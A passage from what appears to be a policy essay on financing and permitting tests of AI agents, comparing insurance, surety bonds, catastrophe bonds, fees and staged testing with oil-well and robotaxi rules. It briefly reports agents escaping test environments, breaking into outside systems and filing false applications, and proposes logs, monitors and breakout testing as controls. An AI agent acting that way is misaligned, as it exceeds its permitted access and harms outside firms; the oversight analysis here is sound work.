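*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) responds to the evidence from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could test an AI system directly by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Even a crude premium rises with the amount of activity, so it discourages a developer from running too many risky tests.

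The last argument is sound but incomplete. It matches Shavell's result about insurers that can't observe care, but a crude premium also penalises careful developers. In the earlier example, the firm's test would earn $400,000, and a $300,000 barrier would make it safe and still worth running. An insurer that couldn't see the barrier would charge $1 million, and the firm would cancel a test that should have gone ahead.

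Trout's strongest example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year that a reactor runs, while the latest government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The insurers had their own money at risk, and they went on to inspect plants and rate their safety. This record shows that insurers can price rare disasters better than officials do. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a reactor design stays in use for decades, while a developer may replace its best model several times a year. Trout accepts that this pace of change is a real difficulty and that the lack of past claims is a smaller one.

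Both sides agree that the market won't do this without help from the law. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory incident reports, audits and tests. Trout also wants transparency rules, along with strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm instead of paying lawyers to hide evidence of negligence. He cites the American laws that made employers liable for workers' injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' safety engineers visited factories, though machinery and working practices also changed.

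For agents, regulators should not rely on the premium to make developers careful. The permit can require monitoring and a tested barrier, and the insurer can base its price on the number and type of runs. If the insurer also receives the logs and can inspect the barrier, its premiums may come to reflect how careful the developer is. Until then, a substantial deductible keeps some of the developer's own money at stake.

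Trout would limit compulsory cover to catastrophes. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits would mostly produce cheap policies, and would rather have the large developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, with captives excluded. If they refused, the government could require cover and make insurers provide it jointly. Catastrophe-only cover suits a company like OpenAI, which can pay for an ordinary break-in from its own funds, but it would not help a clinic that loses its records to an agent from a start-up with $2 million in the bank. Small developers need ordinary liability cover as well. The $25 million to $50 million that specialists now offer is probably enough, provided the policy entitles bystanders to payment.

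## Requiring a bond or deposit

A surety bond or deposit guarantees compensation for bystanders and leaves the loss with the developer, as long as the developer can pay. Insurance also compensates bystanders, but it shifts most of the loss to the insurer. California accepts a bond in place of insurance for driverless car tests, and American regulators have long required bonds from operators of mines, landfills and oil wells.

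Suppose that a permit requires a start-up to post a $5 million surety bond before it tests AI agents for six months.

1. The start-up applies to a surety, usually an insurance company, which checks its finances and may ask for collateral. The surety charges a yearly fee and promises to pay the regulator up to $5 million.
2. The bond sets out what the start-up must do, such as keeping its agents inside the test environment, and which failures entitle the regulator to the money.
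3. If the regulator decides that the start-up has failed, it claims on the bond. The start-up can challenge the decision in court.
4. The surety pays, then demands the same sum from the start-up.
5. If the start-up has met its obligations, the regulator releases the bond. Until then, the surety can't cancel it without giving the regulator notice.

A bank's letter of credit works much like a bond. A cash deposit goes into an account that only the regulator can draw on.

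### Who ends up paying

Suppose an agent escapes during the test and does $3 million of damage to an outside firm. The firm receives $3 million under all three arrangements, but who bears the loss depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Start-up has $10 million | Start-up has only $1 million left |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | Start-up loses $3 million | Start-up loses $1 million, surety loses $2 million |
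| Cash deposit, paid in beforehand | Start-up loses $3 million | Start-up loses $3 million |
| Insurance with a $200,000 deductible | Start-up loses $200,000, insurer loses $2.8 million | Start-up loses $200,000, insurer loses $2.8 million |

The deposit is the most secure option and usually the most expensive. If the start-up's investors expect 10 per cent a year and the account earns 4 per cent, locking up $5 million costs $300,000 a year. A surety that charged 3 per cent would cost $150,000.

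A surety's fee is typically a simple percentage of the sum it promises, and depends mainly on the risk that the customer goes bankrupt, as Boyd explains in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001). An insurer pays whether or not its customer is solvent, so its premium depends much more on how dangerous the customer is. A bond is therefore useful where insurance is weakest, which is when nobody can observe how careful a developer is. A solvent developer must repay the surety, so it still has a reason to be careful.

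The advantage shrinks once the bond exceeds what the developer owns. The firm in the previous section had $10 million and could do $100 million of damage. With a $100 million surety bond, it could still lose only its $10 million, so the $300,000 barrier around its test would save it the same $100,000 as before, plus any reduction in the surety's fee. The surety would have to inspect the barrier, as an insurer would. A $100 million deposit would solve the problem, but the firm couldn't afford one.

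Boyd separates known obligations from uncertain ones. Regulators tend to secure known obligations, such as a landfill owner's duty to cap and monitor the site, with bonds, and uncertain ones, such as liability if the landfill poisons a neighbour's well, with insurance.

### Small oil producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner must plug it so that it doesn't leak. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan well and the state has to plug it. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every producer post a surety bond, a letter of credit or cash. A 1991 rule had covered only some producers.

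*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, compares producers that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet. This was possible because each producer had to comply with the state's requirement when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the regulator had assigned the renewal months. The table, from the paper's online appendix, gives the percentage of producers that left the industry in each year, starting in March.

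| Producers | 2001 | 2002, when the requirement took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The smallest 80 per cent of producers also cut their output by about 5 per cent once they had bonds. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

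After the change, departing producers left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by nearly a quarter, mostly among small producers. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so he compared statewide rates before and after the law, and another change at the same time could explain the fall. He still found a large fall, of 51 per cent, when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The other Texas oil and gas rules that changed in those two years were mostly procedural.

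Boomhower estimates the harm from an orphan well at about $119,900, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. If it is right, having 13 fewer orphan wells a month prevented about $19 million in harm a year.

The bonds were small compared with the cost of cleanup. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) lets a producer cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. Boomhower puts the average cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site at $14,300, so a producer with ten wells would post about 17 per cent of what the state might have to spend. But the smallest fifth of producers took in less than $27,000 a year, so even a $25,000 bond was large for them.

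The most likely explanation for such a large effect is that sureties were selective. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), they based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record, and the producers with the worst environmental records left the market. A surety's refusal kept a producer out of business, which the threat of damages had never done.

Sureties may also have turned away producers who would have plugged their wells. In 2003 the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House, recorded the argument that many small producers couldn't find a reasonably priced bond after the attacks of September 2001. The same could happen to a careful AI start-up with no track record.

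### Bonds set too low

The Texas bonds changed which companies stayed in business, but in the 2015 fiscal year, bond money from bankrupt companies covered less than 16 per cent of what the state spent on plugging wells, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), by the campaign group Environment Texas. The number of orphan wells in the state fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, then rose to 9,715 by August 2015, according to *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, by the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. The bond amounts had been set in 1991.

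The shortfall is far larger offshore, where oil companies must plug their wells and remove their platforms when they finish using them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Offshore Oil and Gas* that the Department of the Interior held about $3.5 billion in bonds for work that could cost $40 billion to $70 billion. In June 2023, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for this work.

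Most of the gap came from waiving the bond for companies that passed a test of financial strength. GAO reported that by October 2015 the department had waived bonds for about $33 billion of the $38.2 billion that companies owed. Surface coal companies have been able to go further and "self-bond", which amounts to a promise to pay, according to GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017). Large AI developers would probably ask for the same treatment. But a test of financial strength measures a company's current finances, and the regulator needs the money when the company can no longer pay.

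The offshore industry reasonably replies that taxpayers have lost little so far. Opportune (2026), a consultancy critical of the bond rules, cites an official figure of about $109 million for abandoned offshore obligations. About $82 million of that came from bankruptcies filed in 2023 and 2024, so the loss may be growing. Losses have been low partly because the government can pursue other companies that once had a stake in a site. In 2020 it ordered ConocoPhillips, Devon and Occidental to pay $24 million after one operator failed. The government couldn't do this with an AI start-up, which has no earlier owners.

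A 2024 rule would have required offshore oil and gas companies to post another $6.9 billion in bonds, roughly $6 billion of it from small businesses. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* reports that in March 2026 the Interior Department proposed to roll the rule back, saying this could save the industry about $484 million a year. If most of that saving comes from not having to buy the bonds, they cost about 7 per cent of their face value each year, which many start-ups would struggle to pay.

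The minimum bond for an onshore oil and gas lease on federal land stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century before the government raised it to $150,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025). In 2019 GAO judged that 84 per cent of the federal bonds it could link to wells were probably too low. California's $5 million requirement for driverless cars is becoming outdated in the same way. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, recommends basing each bond on the factors that determine the cost, such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater. For AI agents, those factors would be the number of runs and what the agents can reach.

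Companies can also transfer an obligation to someone who will never meet it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. A developer could likewise hand a risky test to a small contractor. The permit should therefore require a new bond for the full amount before anyone else takes over a test.

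### Four difficulties

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, borrowed their objections from labour economics. An employer could require a deposit from every new worker and keep it if the worker slacked off, but many workers couldn't raise the money, and the employer would profit by falsely accusing honest ones. Similarly, an environmental bond requires firms to set aside money that small ones don't have, and it gives the regulator a reason to find fault.

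Boyd thinks the second worry is mostly theoretical, provided that the bond's terms are clear and the courts are independent. He found little evidence that governments use environmental bonds for claims the bonds didn't specify. But many are "penal" bonds, which let the government keep the whole sum after a small failure. A start-up that posted $5 million could lose it all over a mishap that cost $20,000 to fix. This works as a penalty if both sides agree to it in advance, but it also makes a large sum depend on the regulator's judgement, so the forfeited money should go to someone other than the regulator.

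Disputes over who caused the damage are common. In 1992 a Pennsylvania tribunal ruled that the state had wrongly kept a coal company's bond, because the state hadn't proved that polluted water beside a road came from the company's mine. Tracing harm to an AI agent could be easier than tracing water to a mine, but only if the developer kept logs and the regulator can see them.

The fourth difficulty is that harm can be discovered late. Anthropic disclosed a break-in by one of its models about eight months after it happened. If the permit had required the regulator to return a bond at the end of a six-month test, the developer would have had its money back before anyone knew there was a victim. The regulator can hold the bond for another year, but on the figures above that adds $300,000 to the cost of a $5 million deposit.

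Boyd also describes a 1983 Georgia case in which people with injury claims tried to collect from a construction company's bond. The court ruled against them because the bond existed to pay for labour and materials, and injury claims could have used up the money. A bond for an AI test protects outside firms only if its terms let them claim against it.

### Bonds that investors pay for

In finance, a bond usually means a loan, and two proposals for AI use the word in that sense. They build on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate account, and the insurer pays them interest. They get their money back unless a disaster that meets the bond's definition strikes, in which case the account pays for the damage. In the AI versions, the developer takes the insurer's place. Unlike a surety, the investors can't demand that the developer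 repay what they lose.

The proposal for AI risk bonds relies on the interest rate to reward safety. Independent auditors would rate each developer, and investors would accept a lower rate from one with a good rating. The supporting model reduces to one equation:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here p is the chance that the AI system does enough harm to trigger a payout, r is what a safe investment returns per dollar, R is what the AI bond returns per dollar if nothing goes wrong, and a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The two sides must be equal, or investors would all move to the better deal. Suppose the safe investment pays 4 per cent and a is 2. If p is 2 per cent, the AI bond has to pay 11.7 per cent. If the developer halves p, the rate falls to 7.7 per cent, which saves it $4 million a year on a $100 million bond.

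A developer could also lower the rate by disclosing more about its system, even if the system was no safer. Investors who understand a system better expect fewer extreme outcomes, and they lose money only when an outcome is extremely bad.

The weak point is that each developer would write its own trigger. The proposal's supporters expect investors to punish a trigger that is vague or too narrow, but the equation implies that investors would lend more cheaply against a narrow one, because it rarely pays out and so makes p smaller. Bystanders want a broad trigger, but they aren't party to the sale, so a regulator would have to set the trigger for them.

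AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds with a more explicit link to safety. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rises or falls with a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score based on outside audits of its safety practices. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent a year and would want a further four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the bonds' value each year. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would hold $350 million to $500 million.

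Developers would therefore pay $5 to $7 for every dollar that victims could expect to receive, because investors charge more for a risk nobody can measure. Investors would also charge for the chance of losing their money just as AI shares were falling. The bonds are meant for disasters, but $500 million would cover only a twentieth of the $10 billion loss in Test B, the rare disaster from the section on estimating harm.

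The larger problem is moral hazard. After a disaster, the investors lose their money and the developer repays none of it. The scheme encourages the developer to be careful only through the surcharge, so it works only if the index distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Insurers also have to make this distinction, and they have mostly failed to do so in computer security.

### Writing a trigger for an AI agent

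AI Frontiers discusses three kinds of trigger for its bonds. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick but hard to define. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments over who caused what, but it gives each developer less reason to be careful. The 2026 incidents provide a way to try out triggers for an ordinary test.

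| Possible trigger | Hugging Face break-in | 18,000 posts on a German wiki | 20 false visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far |
| Outsiders lose more than $1 million | Unknown, because nobody published a total | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| An agent gets into a system without authorisation | Yes | Doubtful | No |
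| An agent uses a login, or creates, changes or deletes data, on a system outside the permit's list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last trigger covers all three, and an engineer can check it against the logs without estimating anybody's losses. It also covers harmless acts, such as an agent posting a polite question on a public forum. The bond's terms could set a scale in advance, with a few thousand dollars forfeited for a stray post and the full sum for a break-in.

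The developer holds the logs, though, and a large forfeit gives it a reason not to look at them. The permit can require the developer to send a copy to an outside custodian as the test runs, and can set a much higher forfeit for an incident that the developer hides. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise between speed and accuracy, in which the measurable event freezes the money and a later decision on liability determines who gets it. This would also suit an ordinary bond.

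So a trigger can specify a breach of containment fairly well, but not how much harm it did. This matches Boyd's division between bonds and insurance. The developer's duties after an escape are known in advance. It must shut the agents down, cancel any passwords they took, search its logs, tell every affected firm, and pay those firms to check their systems. A start-up that runs out of money will abandon these jobs, just as an oil producer abandons a well. A regulator can estimate the cost of these jobs, require a bond for it, and leave the unpredictable losses to insurance.

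### When to require a bond

A regulator should prefer a bond when it can list the developer's duties, can check from records whether the developer has met them, and has reason to fear that the developer won't be around to pay, as with a start-up or a company set up to run a single test. The bond should cover the full cost of the duties, with no exemption for companies that look financially healthy, and should last until new problems are unlikely to be discovered.

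A bond adds little for a developer the size of OpenAI, which can pay for a clean-up anyway and to which losing $5 million would matter little. It also does less than insurance when the possible loss is many times what the developer owns. A surety would then refuse to issue the bond, ask for collateral the developer doesn't have, or charge what an insurer would. Few small developers could find the cash for a deposit instead.

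## Setting a permit fee, and why a fee needs staged testing

Unlike a bond or deposit, a fee is not returned to the developer if nothing goes wrong. Keeping the fee is fair if it pays for the risk, because the test put bystanders at risk even if it hurt nobody. Most permit fees today pay for something other than that risk.

### What existing permit fees pay for

The California Code of Regulations says the state's $3,600 fee for driverless car tests is "for the processing of the application". California DMV (2025) expected the state's proposed new rules to cost the department $2.4 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year after that. At the time, 31 companies had permits to test with a driver, and six of them also had permits to test without one. If each of those 37 permits brought in $3,600 every two years, the fees would raise about $67,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the expected annual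 cost after the first year.

A fee that covered the regulator's whole cost would be reasonable. If the 31 companies split the $2.2 million equally, each would pay about $71,000 a year. But a company with three cars would pay as much as a company with 300, and neither would save anything by driving more safely. Charging by the hour for review time could penalise careful companies, since a thorough safety case takes longer to read. A regulator can charge for both its costs and the risk, as long as it works out the two amounts separately.

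### A fee that doesn't charge twice

The average American vehicle does about 39 cents of expected harm per mile, on the earlier estimate. If a regulator charged a robotaxi company 39 cents a mile, and the courts also made it pay damages after crashes, the company would pay for much of the harm twice and would test too little. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, showed how to avoid this. The developer should remain fully liable, and the fee should cover only what liability misses:

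fee per unit = (1 − s) × expected harm per unit

Here s is the share of the harm that the developer already expects to pay for, through damages or the insurance premium that replaces them. In Shavell's model, s is the chance that a victim sues. In practice, s also falls if courts award too little or the developer can't pay. If officials value a death at $14.2 million and courts award $7.1 million, s for deaths can't exceed one half, even if every family sues. For an insured developer, only the part of the premium that covers expected claims counts towards s, because the rest goes to the insurer's overheads and profit.

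| Per test mile | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or premiums | 35.1 cents | 19.5 cents |
| Fee | 3.9 cents | 19.5 cents |
| Total | 39 cents | 39 cents |
| Fee for 100 cars over two years (6 million miles) | about $230,000 | about $1.2 million |

The same fleet would pay California $4,050 under current rules. If a regulator ignored liability and charged the full 39 cents a mile, the total at s = 0.9 would be 74 cents, nearly double the harm.

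Shavell's first reason for keeping lawsuits alongside the fee is that some operators are more dangerous than others in ways a regulator can't measure. Suppose one fleet causes 20 cents of harm per mile and another causes 60, and the regulator knows only that the average is 40.

| Cents per mile | Safer fleet | More dangerous fleet |
|---|---|---|
| True harm | 20 | 60 |
| Paid under a fee alone | 40 | 40 |
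| Paid under liability alone, with s = 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Paid under liability plus a 20-cent fee | 30 | 50 |

The fee alone leads the safer fleet to drive too little and the more dangerous one too much. Adding liability halves the error for both, because damages depend on the harm each fleet actually causes.

His other reason is that a flat fee doesn't reward care. In the earlier example, a second employee in each test car costs 20 cents a mile and cuts the expected harm from 90 cents to 40. The fee alone gives a company no reason to hire one, because it pays the same either way. If the company also expects to pay half the harm in damages, hiring saves it 25 cents a mile in damages, which is more than the employee costs, so it hires. If it expects to pay only 30 per cent, hiring saves it 15 cents, so it doesn't hire. The regulator therefore has to predict what the company will do and set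 the fee to cover the expected harm that damages won't, which is 20 cents a mile in the first case and 63 cents in the second.

A regulator that can see the precaution can do better by basing the fee on it. Suppose that s is 0.3 and the fee is 63 cents for a car with one employee and 28 cents for a car with two. The second employee then saves the company 35 cents in fees and 15 cents in damages. The total of 50 cents equals the harm avoided, so the company hires that employee. Shavell rules this out by assuming that precautions are costly to verify or come after the state has set the tax. That assumption is fair for how well a company trains its staff, but an inspector can easily count the people in a car.

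### Harm that no lawsuit reaches

A fee is most useful where s is close to zero, because it charges developers for harm that nobody sues over, such as a delayed fire engine, an undiscovered break-in or the sales shops lose when an agent disables their hosting company.

The share s is also close to zero for losses too large for the developer to pay. Test B, from the section on estimating harm, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, so its expected harm is $100,000. A developer with $50 million in assets and insurance could pay at most 0.5 per cent of the $10 billion, so s is 0.005 and the fee is $99,500. As Shavell notes, an operator can often afford a charge based on expected harm even when it could not pay for the actual harm.

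A fee per unit also gives the developer no reason to hide an accident, provided the regulator doesn't raise the rate afterwards.

Shavell suggests that taxes suit pollution, because a tonne of a pollutant does roughly the same harm whoever releases it and victims can rarely prove where it came from. He thinks liability suits crane accidents and oil spills, where the danger varies with the equipment and the crew. A robotaxi crash is much like a crane accident. An AI agent's break-in can be as hard to trace as pollution, while the danger varies between developers as much as it does between cranes. Fees are therefore more useful for agents than for cars, but the variation between developers will make them harder for a regulator to set.

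The main weakness of a fee is that the regulator must estimate the risk before the test. With a new technology, this is far harder than what a court has to do, which is to measure harm that has already happened.

The other weakness is that a fee goes to the public treasury unless the law directs it elsewhere. Under Shavell's formula, the fee raises on average as much as the harm that damages leave unpaid, so if the regulator's estimate is right, a fund that received the fees could pay every victim whom liability fails to compensate. The fund should first pay people who can show a loss but not who caused it. Other victims will never know they were harmed, and their share could buy protection for similar organisations, such as security checks for small hospitals.

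### Putting the risk of a pandemic into a research grant

Biologists have argued about how to weigh this kind of public risk. In 2012, research groups reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such experiments and commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The study estimated the risk of an accident in numbers but described the benefits only in words.

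Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, argue that funders need to estimate only the risks of an experiment, not its benefits. A laboratory accident must go through known steps to become a pandemic, and analysts can estimate the chance of each. Nobody can list the discoveries an experiment might lead to. But grant reviewers already weigh vague benefits against definite costs, so they propose adding the price of the risk to the project's cost and letting reviewers decide as usual.

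Suppose two flu projects cost $1 million each, and charging for risk adds $3 million to one and $100,000 to the other. The riskier project now has to look about 3.6 times as valuable to win the grant. Its researchers also have a reason to find a safer method, since that would lower the charge.

Farquhar and colleagues offer two ways to set the price.

- **Insurance.** The law makes laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and requires them to insure, so the premium is the price. They cite the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, a British research site with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any one party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of animals and farmers bore the lost business.
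- **A central charge.** A body commissioned by the state estimates the expected deaths, converts them into money with the value of a statistical life, and charges the laboratory.

The laboratory pays under either route, but the funder sees the cost in the grant application and ultimately bears it. In an earlier working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) suggest giving the money from the central charge to the agencies that would have to deal with a disaster. The charge can also cover deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist following a published method, which a court would struggle to trace to one laboratory. Gryphon Scientific judged the risk of misuse to be at least as large as the risk of accidents.

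Neither paper gives a price, but a rough one can be calculated from Gryphon Scientific's figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Gryphon also estimated that an escaped flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Together, these figures imply 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the charge for the whole field would be between $1.1 billion and $1.1 trillion a year.

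Other estimates are even further apart. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports that critics of the experiments put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, which would mean an annual charge of at least $28 billion per laboratory. It also cites a defender who put the risk at one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 80 million people, the charge would be about $34,000 a year.

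A $28 billion charge would amount to a ban, and a $34,000 charge would change very little. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an explicit estimate is still better than an implicit one, because people can see and dispute it. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but a regulator has to charge the laboratory a single amount.

Farquhar and colleagues also answer several practical objections.

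- The charge would shrink research budgets. They suggest increasing the budgets to compensate, and this wouldn't defeat the purpose, because a funder with more money still gets more research from it by choosing the safer project.
- Laboratories might stop reporting accidents if reports raised their charges. The assessors could ignore recent accidents, or the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums because of them. Either would protect reporting, but it would also throw away some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous.
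- Separate assessments would create a lot of paperwork. The state could limit the scheme to the riskiest work and set one price for each broad category.
- Research might move to countries without a charge. Journals could refuse papers from laboratories without insurance, although many researchers would stay at the top laboratories anyway.
- Officials might come under pressure to change the estimate, and they have no money of their own at stake, as an insurer does. Farquhar and colleagues don't have a full answer to this one.

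The scheme fits AI companies less well because they don't apply for grants. A company would weigh the charge against its expected profit, and nobody would need to increase its budget.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is also mainly about disagreement over risk. In its model, a single company has built an AI system. People gain from using it, but each extra user adds to the harm to everyone else, and nobody knows how large that harm is. The company can first release the system to a limited number of people, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm. In a second period, the company either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

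Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the company is more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't tell by how much. A tax equal to the harm that actually occurred would lead the company to make the right choices if it shared society's beliefs, but an optimistic company underestimates the tax and releases too much. Strict liability has the same problem, since a developer that believes its agents can't escape won't worry about paying for an escape.

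A fee based on the regulator's own estimate avoids this problem because the company knows the amount in advance. In the model, such a fee can lead to the right final release decision, but the trial is still too large. An optimistic company thinks the trial will probably end in a profitable release, so it will pay more for the trial than it is worth to society.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A system has a million potential users, each of whom would gain $120 from it. The regulator expects each user to cause $220 of harm to others, so every trial user costs society a net $100. The regulator also thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the harm is only $20 per user, in which case a full release would be worth $100 per user. The company puts that chance at 2 in 10. A trial with 100,000 people would certainly show whether the harm is that low, and a trial with 25,000 would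 have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The company pays a fee equal to the expected harm in both periods.

| Trial users | Chance of an answer | Cost of the trial, less users' gains | Net gain on the regulator's odds | Net gain on the company's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 100% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The company chooses 100,000 users. On the regulator's odds, the extra harm uses up everything society stood to gain from the trial.

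The regulator could raise the fee by $100 per trial user, which would lead this company to cut its trial to 25,000 users. But a company that agreed with the regulator about the odds would then cut its trial to 6,250, which is too few. The regulator would need a different fee for each company, and every more optimistic company would claim to agree with the regulator so that it could pay the lower fee.

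Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a trial before full release and, if so, limits the trial's size, to 25,000 in the example. It then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes, because every company in the model wants a trial at least as large as the limit.

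The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real trial of this kind. It shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release without being ordered to. The paper's model predicts that developers will run such trials too rarely and with too many users.

### How the conclusion changed

In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommended mandatory testing combined with liability instead. In that version's model, everyone agreed about the odds, and a trial on a tiny number of people revealed the harm with certainty. The company also chose how novel to make its system, and more novel systems were more uncertain. Regulatory approval alone was not enough, because a company that didn't pay for harm would still build something too risky. Liability alone was not enough if the company's payments couldn't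 exceed its revenue. Mandatory testing with liability came close to the ideal result without requiring developers to ask for approval.

By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had added the disagreement about risk and switched to the two-stage policy. The 2026 version keeps it.

The new result is consistent with the old one. In the 2026 model, the company has already designed its system and can't respond to a lenient rule by building a riskier one, so the 2023 objection to approval doesn't arise. Real developers decide both how ambitious a system to build and how widely to test it, and they also disagree with regulators about the danger. Together, the two models support limiting the size of the test, requiring approval before release and keeping the developer liable throughout.

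### What the model leaves out

The largest omission for bystanders is payment for the harm done during the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues count that harm, which is why they limit the size of the trial. But they add up everyone's gains and losses, so a payment from the company to a victim doesn't change the total. In the example, a trial with 25,000 users and no fee would cause an expected $5.5 million of harm to others, while the company collected up to $3 million from its users.

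Charging the company $220 per trial user, on top of the limit, would make it pay for the harm. The table already includes this fee, and the company would still run the trial on either set of odds. The limit stops an optimistic company from testing too much, but without the fee, the company would leave the cost of even a well-sized trial to bystanders.

Guerreiro and colleagues examine a company that can't pay more than it earns in each period. A fee then takes all the revenue from the trial, so the company loses nothing more by making the trial larger. A permit can reduce this problem by collecting the fee before the trial starts, so a start-up has to raise the money from investors.

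The model's other assumptions fit AI agents less well. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's July test harmed an outside firm even though it had no users. The model has only one company, so waiting never means losing ground to a rival. It also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, but stolen data can't be recalled. If a release couldn't be reversed, the best policy under the model would be to skip the trial and either release the system or forbid it, depending on the expected harm.

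The most debatable assumption is that the regulator estimates the odds correctly. A developer may be optimistic because it knows its own system better. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers are better informed and disagreement is limited. They also note a 2025 finding by the economist Joshua Gans that, in a model without hidden beliefs, taxes set in advance could achieve the ideal outcome. The case for a two-stage permit is therefore strongest for new systems whose risk nobody has measured, and it weakens as evidence accumulates.

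### Resetting the fee at each stage

Staged testing also limits the damage when the regulator sets the wrong fee. Suppose the regulator charges a robotaxi company on the assumption that its cars do 39 cents of harm per mile, but they turn out to be ten times as dangerous. Liability covers its usual share of the extra harm, and the company pays nothing for the rest.

| Harm left unpaid | First stage of 100,000 miles | Whole test of 6 million miles |
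|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | $35,000 | $2.1 million |
| s = 0.5 | $176,000 | $10.5 million |

If the regulator discovers a mistake after 100,000 miles, bystanders suffer a sixtieth of the harm they would if it discovered the mistake at the end. So a permit should limit the amount of testing in each stage as well as set a fee, and the regulator should revise the fee before allowing the next stage.

The earlier method for thin data can supply the new rate. With s = 0.5, the injury part of the fee for an untested car would start at about 21 cents a mile. It would fall to 14 cents after a million miles with no injuries, or rise to 28 cents after a million miles with three injuries.

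If a developer's rate rises after injuries, the developer again has a reason to hide them. The regulator can weaken that incentive by raising the rate only for events that outsiders can confirm, such as an injury with a police report. Near misses that a developer reports should not raise its fee, but the regulator can use them to improve its estimates for all developers.

California already requires companies to test self-driving cars in stages. Its rules set a minimum mileage for each stage and no maximum. The minimum keeps a company from moving to driverless cars too soon, but it doesn't stop one from putting 300 cars on the road in the first month, before anyone has learned much from the first ten.

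## Building a scheme for tests of AI agents

A regulator that wanted to issue permits for tests of AI agents could copy much from California's rules for driverless cars. The table lists the main rules and the nearest equivalent of each for agents.

| Rule for cars | Equivalent for agents | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Approved roads, hours and weather | A list of outside systems the agents may use, with the owners' consent | Well, until an agent gets out |
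| Safety driver | Live monitoring that can stop a run | Only with automated monitors |
| Minimum miles at each stage | A minimum and a maximum number of runs at each stage | Well |
| Safety case | The same, plus an outside team that tries to break out of the test environment | Well |
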